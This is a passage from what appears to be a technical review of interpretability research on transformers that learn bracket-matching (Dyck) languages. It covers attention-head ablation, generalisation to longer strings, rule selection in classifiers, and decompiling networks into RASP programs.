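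Wen and colleagues infer from the nature of the task that the patterns in these plots are irrelevant, and do not report an intervention. Someone who saw the plots without knowing the task might guess that the networks were matching brackets. A network that passed its input through unchanged would score 100%, so the attention may have had some effect, perhaps a harmful one. Cutting the attention links to the closing brackets would show whether it did.

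### Whether the other heads may adapt

In a network with one head per layer, no other head in the same layer can take over if that head is disabled. Larger networks have many heads, which makes it harder to define what each one contributes. If two heads both attend to the stack top, for example, disabling either one changes little, so each looks unimportant, but the network fails when both are disabled. If training continues after a head is removed, another may develop the same function, so even a head that was essential can prove replaceable.

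In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of one head at a time to zero in a trained English-to-French translation model and left everything else fixed. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and for 4 of those 8, removing the head improved it. The other 88 heads were not necessarily useless, because when heads were removed together from across the whole model, quality held up until about 20% were gone and then fell sharply.

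In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied a language model with 144 heads and found two that linked words by their roles in a described event. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both attended strongly from "agitated" to "he". Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any of the language tasks they tested. For some tasks, disabling other heads raised accuracy, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by making its attention uniform. This is a milder intervention than setting its output to zero, because the head still passes on an average of its values, and the bracket networks with uniform attention show that such an average can be useful.

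Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reached a more favourable conclusion about readable heads. They gave each of the 48 heads that process the source sentence in an English-to-Russian model an adjustable gate, then continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates, so the remaining heads could adapt as others were removed. Removing 38 heads lowered BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality, by only 0.15. The heads that survived longest were mostly readable ones that attended to a neighbouring word, a grammatically related word or the rarest word in the sentence. As the number of heads shrank, some functions moved to the remaining heads, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammar.

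Wen and colleagues suggest that these papers disagree because they define importance differently. Readable heads often look unimportant when the other heads are held fixed, but when the others can adapt, the heads that remain tend to be readable. Both definitions have drawbacks. Holding the other heads fixed tests the network in a situation that ordinary training never prepares it for. Retraining may change what the surviving heads do, so their importance is weaker evidence about the original network.

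The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because adaptation can also erase the advantage of the supposedly important heads. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads from a similar translation model and then retrained what was left. They either kept most of the heads in the layers that Voita and colleagues had identified as important, or removed most of them:

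| Heads removed | BLEU, important layers mostly kept | BLEU, important layers mostly removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.09 | 29.09 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

The choice of which heads to keep made almost no difference. Voita and colleagues let training decide which heads to keep, whereas Budhraja and colleagues chose them in advance and then trained the remaining heads for up to 30 passes through the data so they could compensate. The heads that survive when training decides are therefore not necessarily ones the network needs.

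*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) uses a model simple enough that the number of heads the task requires is known in advance. It removes heads one by one, rescaling the output to compensate, and finds that only about one head per hidden feature of the data has to remain. When a model has more heads than features, many heads can therefore look dispensable even though the features they track are essential.

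### Several mechanisms inside one pretrained model

Different solutions can also coexist inside a single large model. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven older language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The models had to complete lines of code such as `print(str(str(691`, which needs three closing parentheses. Each model has a separate token for one, two, three and four closing parentheses in a row, so it has to pick the right one of the four.

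All seven models were almost perfect with one or two parentheses. With four parentheses, all four GPT-2 models scored 0% and Llama 2 scored 1%, while Pythia scored 83% and CodeLlama 87%. To find out why, Rai and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the model's last matrix, as if that head alone made the prediction, and checked which of the four tokens scored highest.

In CodeLlama, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate at one of the four lengths, 6 at two lengths and only one at all four. That head was almost 100% accurate at every length, better than the whole model's average of 96%, and it attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open. Success at a single length shows little, because a head that always favours `)))` would be right whenever three parentheses are needed and wrong otherwise.

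Rai and colleagues argue that the models fail because too many unreliable heads outweigh the reliable ones. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. They amplified the same ten heads at every length, and accuracy on one and two parentheses did not fall, so the heads were not simply pushing the model towards longer answers. The model evidently contained a mechanism that could solve the task, but its normal output did not show it.

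In Pythia, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and amplifying either set raised accuracy to about 100%. In the small bracket networks, cutting one link made the network fail because nothing else supplied the answer. In a model with redundant heads like Pythia, disabling one useful set might change little because the other remains, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the disabled set was unused. Amplifying a set shows that it can produce the right answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. Rai and colleagues also caution that their synthetic prompts, which vary only in a three-digit number and the depth of nesting, may exaggerate the effect.

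Rai and colleagues also compared their ranking of heads with one based on activation patching, and the two overlapped only partly. Some of the heads that patching ranked as important act at earlier positions, where they gather information for later heads. When they amplified five of these in GPT-2 Medium along with its ten most reliable heads, accuracy on four parentheses fell from about 100% to 4%, so the five heads helped the computation only at their normal strength.

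## Telling solutions apart by their behaviour on unseen sequences

Interventions need access to a network's internals. A simpler test is to leave the network alone and give it strings unlike its training data.

Researchers have mostly tested next-token predictors on longer strings. They have also tested classifiers, which label a complete string as valid or invalid, on strings where two plausible rules lead to opposite labels.

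### How a small imbalance grows with length

Wen and colleagues tested their next-token predictors on prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times as long as the training strings. Networks that had been nearly perfect at familiar lengths were much less accurate on these prefixes. The balance condition suggests that this may be because finished pairs cancel only approximately, so each pair leaves some error, and longer prefixes can contain more pairs.

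The balance violation measures how far a network is from balance. It takes the two quantities from the approximate theorem, the size $S$ of one pair's residue and the size $P$ of the attention output for a short reference prefix, and averages their ratio over all querying brackets $q$ and all pairs, each identified by its opening bracket $b$:

$$\beta = \operatorname*{average}_{q,\,b}\ \frac{S(q,b)}{P(q)}.$$

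Suppose the ratio is 0.02 for every pair and all the residues point in the same direction. The longest training strings have 13 pairs, whose residues add up to at most about a quarter of the reference output. A prefix of 450 symbols has about 220 finished pairs, whose residues add up to 4.4 times the reference output and would mask the signal from the open brackets. The total grows more slowly if the residues point in different directions.

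Among networks trained in the standard way, those with a higher balance violation tended to be less accurate on the long prefixes. All of these networks had a fixed minimal first layer, so their mistakes must have come from the second layer. A network without this fixed layer could also lose track of depth, which the balance violation would not detect.

### A training term that encourages balance

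Wen and colleagues then added a penalty to the training objective. They take a training string $s$ and put a random block $p_r$ of $r$ nested pairs in front of it, where $r$ is between 1 and D. For example, if $s$ starts with `([]` and the block is `[()]`, the network reads `[()]([]`. The block leaves the stack empty, so the correct predictions for $s$ stay the same. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the network's outputs on $s$ with and without the block:

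$$R(s) = \operatorname*{average}_{r,\,p_r}\ \big\lVert T(s \mid p_r s) - T(s)\big\rVert^2 .$$

$T(s)$ stands for the network's scores for each possible next symbol, before the final softmax, at every position of $s$. Wen and colleagues call this method contrastive regularisation. It lowered the balance violation and raised accuracy on the long prefixes.

This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the training and accuracy changed with it. The penalty reduces the imbalance, but it also trains the network on strings slightly longer than the originals, since with D = 4 the block adds up to eight brackets. It also directly teaches the network that finished material at the start of a string does not matter, which is most of what the network needs to handle long strings.

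A second experiment gives some reason to suspect that these other effects matter. Wen and colleagues repeated the study with prefixes instead of complete strings. This time the balance violation did not predict accuracy on long strings, but the penalty still reduced the violation and significantly improved accuracy. If less balanced networks do no worse, the improvement is harder to attribute to better balance.

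The theorem covers only networks that are perfect at every length and gives no ranking of imperfect ones, so the exception does not contradict it. The average could also hide an important difference, since residues can add up in one network and partly cancel in another with the same $\beta$.

### Dilution on longer strings

Even in a perfectly balanced network, the signal from each open bracket weakens as the string grows. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* proposes normalising the output of the attention block to restore it. The paper takes this idea from a different task, in which a network must list the symbols it has not yet seen, and then tests it on next-token predictors for Dyck(8, 10).

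These predictors were trained on strings of up to 700 symbols. The paper scores them by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. After an opening bracket below the maximum depth, the correct distribution gives 1/2 to the matching closing bracket and 1/16 to each of the eight opening brackets. A network that identifies the right closing bracket but gives it 0.4, and splits the rest equally among the opening brackets, has a distance of 0.1. A network that cannot identify the right closing bracket, and splits the 1/2 equally among all eight closing brackets, has a distance of 0.44.

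Normalising the output also helped on longer strings in the other bounded Dyck languages in the paper. Distances were larger when the maximum depth was small, probably because the networks assigned the wrong probability to the string ending. Networks that normalised both the input and the output of each block still reliably distinguished complete strings from incomplete ones, so a large distance does not always mean that a network fails to match brackets.

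Among the 100 networks for each placement of the normalisation, the learning rate could vary a thousandfold and the weight decay a millionfold. Some networks may therefore have trained badly, so the spread among them is not a reliable measure of how many different solutions exist.

### Learning a language without generalising to longer strings

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tests seven theories of what transformers can do by comparing their predictions with the results of training. In its Dyck task, a network must give a sequence of answers for each string, and a string counts as correct only if every answer is right. The network must get at least 90% of strings right to pass.

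Two experiments tested small transformers. The first trained and tested four-layer networks at the same input size, for sizes up to 256. The second trained networks on input sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It used three model sizes, nine position encodings and five sets of starting weights, making 135 networks per language, and a language passed if at least one of its networks succeeded.

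| Language | Same size as in training | Up to eight times larger |
|---|---|---|
| One type, bounded depth | passed | failed |
| One type, unlimited depth | failed | passed |
| Two types, bounded depth | passed | failed |
| Two types, unlimited depth | failed | failed |

The second row looks paradoxical because a network that handles every size up to 256 after training on small strings should be able to learn the large ones directly. The results probably differ because the two experiments used different networks. The first always used one architecture and one position encoding, while the second could succeed with any of 27 designs.

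Six of the seven theories apply to the bounded languages, which are more relevant here, and all six predict that these languages are easy. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that a simple programming language called C-RASP can handle Dyck(k, D). Its programs move information between positions only by counting, and a head with uniform attention can do each count. This agrees with the proof by Wen and colleagues that uniform attention is enough at every length. But none of the 135 networks learned a solution that works at every length.

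However, the scoring is very strict. A network that gets each element of its answer right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, gets a 32-element answer entirely right 97% of the time but a 256-element answer only 77% of the time. It fails the test even though it is no worse at individual brackets in the longer answer. Yao and colleagues scored each closing bracket separately and only doubled the length, and they found near-perfect generalisation with one of their three position encodings. A network can therefore pass one of these tests and fail the other.

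Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large pretrained language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. None passed for any of the four languages at size 128.

### A string on which two rules disagree

A network that fails on long strings has not learned the general solution, but the failure doesn't show what it learned instead. Li and colleagues designed a more informative test, in which the network's classification of a new string indicates which of two rules it follows.

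Each of their 270 one-type classifiers reads a string of up to 40 brackets and gives its verdict at an end marker. Half of the 200,000 training strings were correctly nested. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Li and colleagues left out every string that has equal numbers but is badly nested, such as `())(()`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
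| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counting rule compares only the numbers of opening and closing brackets, three of each, so it accepts the string. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never drop below zero, so it rejects the string because the depth is negative at position 3. The two rules agree on every training string.

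This ambiguity arises because a classifier gives only one output per sequence. A next-token predictor for one bracket type must predict at every position whether a closing bracket is legal, which is the case exactly when more brackets have opened than closed so far. Comparing the totals at every position is the same as checking the nesting, so a predictor that counts correctly also tracks the nesting correctly. The results below therefore do not carry over directly to the networks of Wen and colleagues or Sharma and colleagues.

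Li and colleagues tested each classifier on 1,000 of the omitted strings. These strings are all badly nested, so a network that follows the nesting rule rejects every one and a network that follows the counting rule rejects none.

### Three clusters of behaviour

Li and colleagues grouped the networks by which of these strings they accepted and found three clusters. Networks in one cluster accepted nearly all the strings, as the counting rule does, while those in another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule does.

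The 18 networks in the third cluster unexpectedly accepted a string if it began with `(` and rejected it if it began with `)`. They would accept `())(()`, for example, but reject `)(()()`. They therefore rejected about 55% of the test strings, the share that begin with `)`. They cannot have used this rule on strings like those in training, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid ones, and all 18 networks were at least 99% accurate on such strings.

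Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the network learns to override it on familiar strings but falls back on it for unfamiliar ones. This is supported by the fact that many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier gone through a stage of rejecting about 55% of the test strings. Li and colleagues could check individual verdicts at only five saved points in training, so they cannot confirm that the first-symbol rule was responsible every time.

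They describe rule-following as categorical, meaning that a network follows one rule or another and not a mixture, but the results only partly support this. Of the 180 networks with two or three layers, 28 rejected at least 90% of the test strings and about 20 rejected fewer than 10%. The other 130 or so fell in between, and many of them presumably follow neither rule consistently. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every test string.

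A high rejection rate does not by itself show that a network has learned the nesting rule, because one that rejected every unfamiliar string would also get a perfect score. Early in training, the networks did tend to reject these strings, perhaps because the invalid training strings were much more varied than the valid ones.

### Depth, weight decay and timing

The number of layers made a large difference. Of the 90 one-layer networks, 61 accepted every test string, and none learned the nesting rule. This fits Yang and colleagues' construction, which needs a second layer to check for negative depths.

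Two-layer networks tended to follow the nesting rule, and only 2% of them rejected fewer than a fifth of the test strings. Three-layer networks varied widely, so adding a layer doesn't consistently make networks favour the more sophisticated rule.

Weight decay made behaviour more consistent, but it pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting. Every one-layer network with weight decay learned to count, and all 18 first-symbol networks were trained without it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight decay favours the simplest rule, unless the simplest rule depends on the architecture.

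For comparison, Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so none had learned to count.

Networks that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after reaching 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Their accuracy on those strings did not show that the rule they followed was still changing.

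### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then asked whether attention on familiar strings could predict a network's verdicts on unfamiliar ones. They used the heads whose attention from the end marker separates positions with negative depth from the rest, and counted a head as hierarchical if it did so on at least 80% of the relevant strings. They call the two main kinds violation-detecting and sign-matching heads:

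| String | Positions with negative depth | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())())` | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
| `())(((` | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| `())(()` | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

A sign-matching head favours positions with negative depth if the final bracket's depth is negative, and positions with non-negative depth otherwise. In the first string the final bracket has negative depth, so both kinds of head favour the same positions. The third string is one of those left out of training, which all end at depth zero, so a sign-matching head always favours their harmless positions.

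Having either kind of head predicts that a network follows the nesting rule. Among the networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings. The reverse prediction is weaker, because only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head.

This is an impressive result for a method that uses only familiar strings. However, depth and weight decay also affect which rule a network learns, so Li and colleagues tested how much the attention adds. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other network, where 0.5 is guesswork:

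| Information used | New networks with familiar settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar networks are available for comparison, the training settings alone predict a network's rule better than attention does. When the combination of settings is new, the settings are almost useless for predicting the rule, but attention still helps.

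The five statistics in the middle row did slightly better than the readable pattern of the hierarchical heads. They include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the end of the string, and none of them involves nesting. Attention therefore contains information about the rule, but extracting it does not require understanding the pattern.

### Removing the attention patterns

To find out whether these networks use their hierarchical heads, Li and colleagues made the attention uniform in every head at once. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average. The largest drop in a network with hierarchical heads was 7.7%. On the omitted strings the effects were much larger, and they differed between the two kinds of head:

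- In networks with violation-detecting heads, uniform attention reduced the share of badly nested strings that the network rejected, as one would expect if the heads help to check the nesting.
- In networks with sign-matching heads, uniform attention increased that share.

Sign-matching heads are thus associated with the nesting rule across networks, but within a network they interfere with it. Making attention uniform in one head at a time produced the same but smaller effects, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

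One possible explanation is that a sign-matching head draws attention away from the violation. In `())(()`, the violation is at position 3, which the head gives less weight than any other bracket. Uniform attention weights all brackets equally, which could make the violation easier to detect. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes such heads more common.

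A detail in the appendix weakens the conclusion. Removing the two kinds of head has opposite effects when Li and colleagues classify the heads by their behaviour on the omitted strings. When they classify them by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing either kind tends to reduce the rejection of badly nested strings. The difference arises because 25% of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favouring violations on the omitted ones. Heads that interfere with the nesting rule can therefore be identified by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, but sign-matching on familiar strings does not, on average, indicate a harmful head.

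The ablation's effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would see almost no effect and might conclude that the attention patterns did not matter. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but are unreliable on others.

A simpler possibility is that the network loses its ability to check nesting altogether but still classifies familiar strings almost perfectly. Comparing totals is enough to classify every familiar string, and uniform attention is well suited to this. In either case, an ablation that changes nothing on familiar strings is weak evidence that the ablated mechanism is unimportant.

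### The same question for next-token predictors

Li and colleagues did a similar study of 79 six-layer next-token predictors trained to turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", for example, the networks had to produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" They differed essentially only in their starting weights and the order of the training data.

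In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", whereas moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences, but on new sentences some followed one rule and some the other. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main auxiliary just before the question. These networks were more likely to move the right verb in new sentences, but the link was less reliable than for the bracket classifiers. Of the 59, 76% favoured the grammatical rule, compared with the 96% above.

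Disabling these heads had almost no effect. The average probability of the right verb on new sentences changed by +0.002 with one method and −0.007 with another, and all 59 networks stayed perfect on familiar sentences. The pattern predicted behaviour but neither helped nor harmed it. The only evidence that a predictive head can work against the rule it predicts therefore comes from the bracket classifiers, and Li and colleagues present it only as proof that such cases exist.

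They conclude more broadly that interpretability can be useful for finding patterns that predict how a network treats new data, even if the network doesn't use those patterns, much as a genetic marker can predict a trait without causing it. This is reasonable as long as there are many similar networks from which to learn the correlation. They trained hundreds of networks to do so, but someone with a single large model usually has no similar networks to compare it with.

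### Changing the data to choose the rule

If the training data fit more than one rule, changing the data might determine which rule a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this on the bracket classifiers of Li and colleagues. They wanted to steer training towards one rule without showing a network any string that the two rules classify differently.

Their method compares how tightly the loss constrains the weights around each solution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. The local learning coefficient is

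$$\lambda = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\ \log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon)}{V(\varepsilon/2)},$$

the number of times the volume halves when the allowed loss halves. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with $d$ weights, $V$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$ and $\lambda = d/2$. If many weights can change without affecting the loss, $\lambda$ is smaller.

Bayesian theory favours solutions with a small $\lambda$. If two solutions fit $n$ training examples equally well, then the odds between them are roughly

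$$\frac{p(\text{counting})}{p(\text{nesting})} \approx n^{\,\lambda_{\text{nesting}}-\lambda_{\text{counting}}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ for the nesting solution should therefore make training more likely to end in the counting solution. This prediction assumes that ordinary training favours solutions much as Bayesian theory describes, which Wang and Murfet acknowledge is a hypothesis.

They took 1,024 training strings and estimated how giving each one more weight would change $\lambda$ for three networks that mostly nested and three that mostly counted. Then they looked for strings that affected the two groups differently, and found two recognisable types:

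- "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(()())))`. They raised $\lambda$ more for the nesting networks.
- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their depth is below zero at least as often as above it. An example is `)(()))`. They raised $\lambda$ more for the counting networks.

Both rules reject strings of either type, so adding them doesn't directly tell a network which rule to follow. Wang and Murfet replaced some of the invalid training strings with thousands of new ones of one type or the other. They then trained 100 three-layer networks on each version of the data, with the same ten sets of training-data orders and starting weights in combination:

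| Training data | Average share of omitted strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | 49.7% |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The architecture and training settings were the same, so how often each solution appears depends on the details of the data, even when every candidate rule fits the data perfectly. The almost equal strings had a weaker effect in the other direction. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect to how common these strings already were. About 3,700 in 100,000 random strings were almost equal, compared with about 500 that were almost nested.

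The evidence for the theory behind the method is more mixed. Wang and Murfet measured $\lambda$ for 15 of the original networks on the new data. As predicted, the almost nested strings raised it substantially for the nesting networks and hardly at all for the counting ones. The almost equal strings should have raised it for the counting networks, but they lowered it for all the networks, most of all for the nesting ones. This still favours nesting, but not for the reason Wang and Murfet expected. They suggest that the calculation, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

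They also compared the new data only with the original data. Training on an equally large set of other difficult invalid strings would show whether shifting the balance between the rules requires the strings chosen with the calculation, or whether many other hard examples would also shift it.

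## Replacing a trained network with a simpler model or a program

A good interpretation of a network should predict what the network does on new strings. To test an interpretation, researchers build a simpler model that works as the interpretation describes and compare its predictions with the network's. For example, to test the claim that the second layer looks up the stack top, a researcher can overwrite that layer's attention so that all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position, without changing the rest of the network. If the claim captures everything that matters, the predictions should stay the same on both familiar and unfamiliar strings.

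### Keys and queries with fewer dimensions

Friedman and colleagues ran this test on their Dyck(20, 10) networks, whose second layer attends to the last unmatched bracket. They simplified that layer in three ways.

The first was singular value decomposition. They collected the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and found the perpendicular directions along which these 32-dimensional vectors are largest, in order of importance. If the columns of $V_r$ are the first r directions, the simplified score between a query $q$ and a key $k$ is

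$$(V_r^\top q)\cdot(V_r^\top k).$$

The second method was clustering, which replaces each key and query with the average of a group of similar ones. The third was one-hot attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position. Only the first two depend on a sample of data.

They then compared the original and simplified networks on strings with familiar and unfamiliar structures. A string's structure is its order of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. Another test set contained strings from Dyck(20, 20) that were nested more deeply than the training strings.

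| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Keys and queries cut to four dimensions | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structure | perfect | nearly always the same prediction | faithful |
| New structure | near-perfect | considerably less faithful | faithful |
| Deeper nesting | about 75% | considerably less faithful | slightly more accurate than the original |

Someone who tested only on familiar structures would conclude that four dimensions out of 32 explain the attention. Clustering had the same problem.

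### What the simplified networks miss

When the reduced network attends to the wrong bracket, that bracket is usually an even number of positions away from the right one. On `([{()`, for example, the depth at the end is 3 and the stack top is `{`. If the network is off by two levels, it attends to the `(` at position 1 and predicts `)` instead of `}`.

Whether the depth is odd or even is one of the most prominent features of the keys and queries, so it survives the reduction. Finer differences, such as that between depth 1 and depth 3, are partly in weaker directions, which the reduction discards. These directions account for little of the variation between vectors, but the network needs them to choose between brackets that are two levels apart.

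The loss rarely shows on familiar structures, partly because they are short. A structure is unlikely to occur twice by chance unless it is short, and the longest string in the familiar set has 30 symbols. Short strings contain few brackets that the network could confuse with the stack top. If the stack top outscores each competing bracket by 6 points in the original network and by 4 in the reduced one, its attention weight falls only from 99.8% to 98.2% with one competing bracket, but from 95% to 73% with 20. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because the reduced network also attended to wrong positions on new structures of at most 32 symbols.

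The original network often handled strings of depth 11 and 12 correctly where a simplified version with eight dimensions failed. The training strings never went beyond depth 10, so the decomposition had no deeper examples. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may represent the new depths partly in directions that the decomposition dropped. Fitting the simplification to deeper strings might help, but a researcher would first have to know which unfamiliar strings matter.

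One-hot attention errs in the opposite direction. On deep strings, the original network often gives the stack top the largest weight but also gives a lot to other brackets, and the mixture leads to a wrong prediction. One-hot attention corrects some of these mistakes by putting all the weight on the bracket that had the most. It is also the simplification closest to the stack-like description of these networks. That description identifies the right position but overestimates how well the network handles deep nesting, while a plot of the first few dimensions, which looks equally stack-like, underestimates it.

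Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap came from a head that helps repeat words from earlier in the file. Reducing it to 16 dimensions left 75% of the predictions for repeated words unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% on other languages. More deeply nested Java showed no gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the right closing bracket.

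All these tests simplified one attention head at a time and kept the rest of the network. A full account of the algorithm would require replacing the other parts too.

### Rewriting the whole network

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) try to replace a trained transformer with a program in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to a transformer's operations. Their dialect has four main instructions: `select` computes attention scores, `aggregate` takes the weighted average, `element_wise_op` performs the function of a feed-forward network, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the next symbol.

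They begin with a translation that loses nothing, provided that LayerNorm can divide by a fixed constant instead of by each vector's own size. The first layer's input at position i is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ identify the symbol and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, an attention score expands into four terms:

$$t_i^\top E^\top M E\, t_j + t_i^\top E^\top M P\, p_j + p_i^\top P^\top M E\, t_j + p_i^\top P^\top M P\, p_j.$$

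Each term becomes its own line of code, with a matrix whose rows and columns stand for symbols or positions. A person can read this matrix directly, whereas the entries of $W_Q$ have no particular meaning on their own. The translation produces such a line for every path information can take through the network. A network with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines, but one with four layers and four heads becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

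Nearly all of the program's lines turn out to be unnecessary. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to keep the predictions similar to the original's while closing as many gates as possible. A closed gate replaces whatever the connection carried with a learned constant. They prune whole components first, then individual paths, then the separate terms of each attention score, so they never have to write out the full program. Finally, they try to replace the remaining functions and matrices with simple ones from a library, such as "attend to the same symbol" or "attend to the previous position". If nothing fits, they simplify the matrix by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers, or plot what the function does to sample inputs.

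A program counts as a successful replacement if its match accuracy is at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of strings on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position. The networks were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, but the comparison uses strings of up to 150, so the program must also match the network on strings longer than any it was trained on.

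### A four-line program for nested brackets

The tested languages include Dyck(1, D) for four depths. In the paper, "Dyck-2" means depth two with one bracket type, not two bracket types. At each position, the network must list all the symbols that may legally come next.

| Language | Network | Lines in the program | Match accuracy after pruning | After further simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
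| Dyck(1, 2) | 1 layer, 1 head | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Dyck(1, 3) | 1 layer, 1 head | none found | | |
| Dyck(1, 4) | 1 layer, 2 heads | 4 | 100% | 99% |
| Dyck(1, 12) | 4 layers, 2 heads | 14 | 92% | 99% |

The program for Dyck(1, 4) is the shortest. Its first line averages all the symbols so far with uniform attention, which gives the shares of start tokens, opening brackets and closing brackets. The second line applies a function to these three shares, and the last two turn the result into predictions. Since there is exactly one start token, its share reveals the length of the string, and the depth is

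$$d = \frac{\text{share of `(`} - \text{share of `)`}}{\text{share of start}}.$$

| Prefix | Start | `(` | `)` | Depth | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()` | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1 | `(` or `)` |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | `)` |
| `(())` | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | `(` or the end |

An opening bracket is legal if the depth is below 4, a closing bracket if it is above 0, and the end if it is 0.

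A program with uniform attention reproduces this trained network's behaviour almost perfectly, which fits the proof by Wen and colleagues that uniform attention is enough. But Dyck(1, 4) requires only counting, so the result is weak evidence about languages with several bracket types.

The 99% match accuracy applies to a program whose second line still contains a learned function. Huang and colleagues worked out the three rules by looking at that function's output on sample inputs, so the accuracy is not a direct test of the rules. Their programs often contain learned functions. Across all the tasks, library functions replaced only 19% of the feed-forward operations and 34% of the `select` operations.

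The program for Dyck(1, 12) works in a similar way but includes extra terms that correct one another's errors. Every operation in it comes from the first of the network's four layers. The program reproduces 99% of the network's answers without the other three layers, even though an attention plot from one of them might look meaningful.

### Unequal weights in the program for depth two

In the program for Dyck(1, 2), attention gives opening and closing brackets different weights, so the average contains weighted counts. Huang and colleagues relate this to the "unbalanced" attention patterns of Wen and colleagues. They note that such patterns may cause errors on sufficiently long strings, but that this program makes none up to length 150.

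The comparison is loose because unequal weights do not necessarily violate the balance condition, which only compares different closing brackets at depth 1 or more. Dyck(1, 2) has just one such bracket. Unequal weights can also be harmless in practice. If an opening bracket counts twice as much as a closing one, `(())` gives weighted counts of 4 and 2, and the feed-forward network only has to check for a ratio of 2 to 1 instead of 1 to 1.

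### Networks without a short program

The Dyck(1, 3) network was as small as the one for Dyck(1, 2) and perfect at every length tested, but its behaviour changed too much when Huang and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a fixed scaling. It may still use a simple algorithm. The hand-built networks of Yao and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues use LayerNorm to remove the factor of $1/i$ from an average, which a fixed scaling cannot do. The trained network may do something similar, but nobody has checked.

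Of the 17 formal languages in the study, 14 had a network that worked on longer strings, and the method found a program for 9 of those 14. It found none for the other 3. Of 11 other tasks, such as sorting and copying, 8 had networks that worked at longer lengths, and the method found programs for all of these networks.

Huang and colleagues conclude that networks able to handle longer strings often implement simple programs internally. The correlation is strong, but for each task they searched over many training settings and picked the network that did best on long strings, so their sample doesn't show what a typical training run produces.

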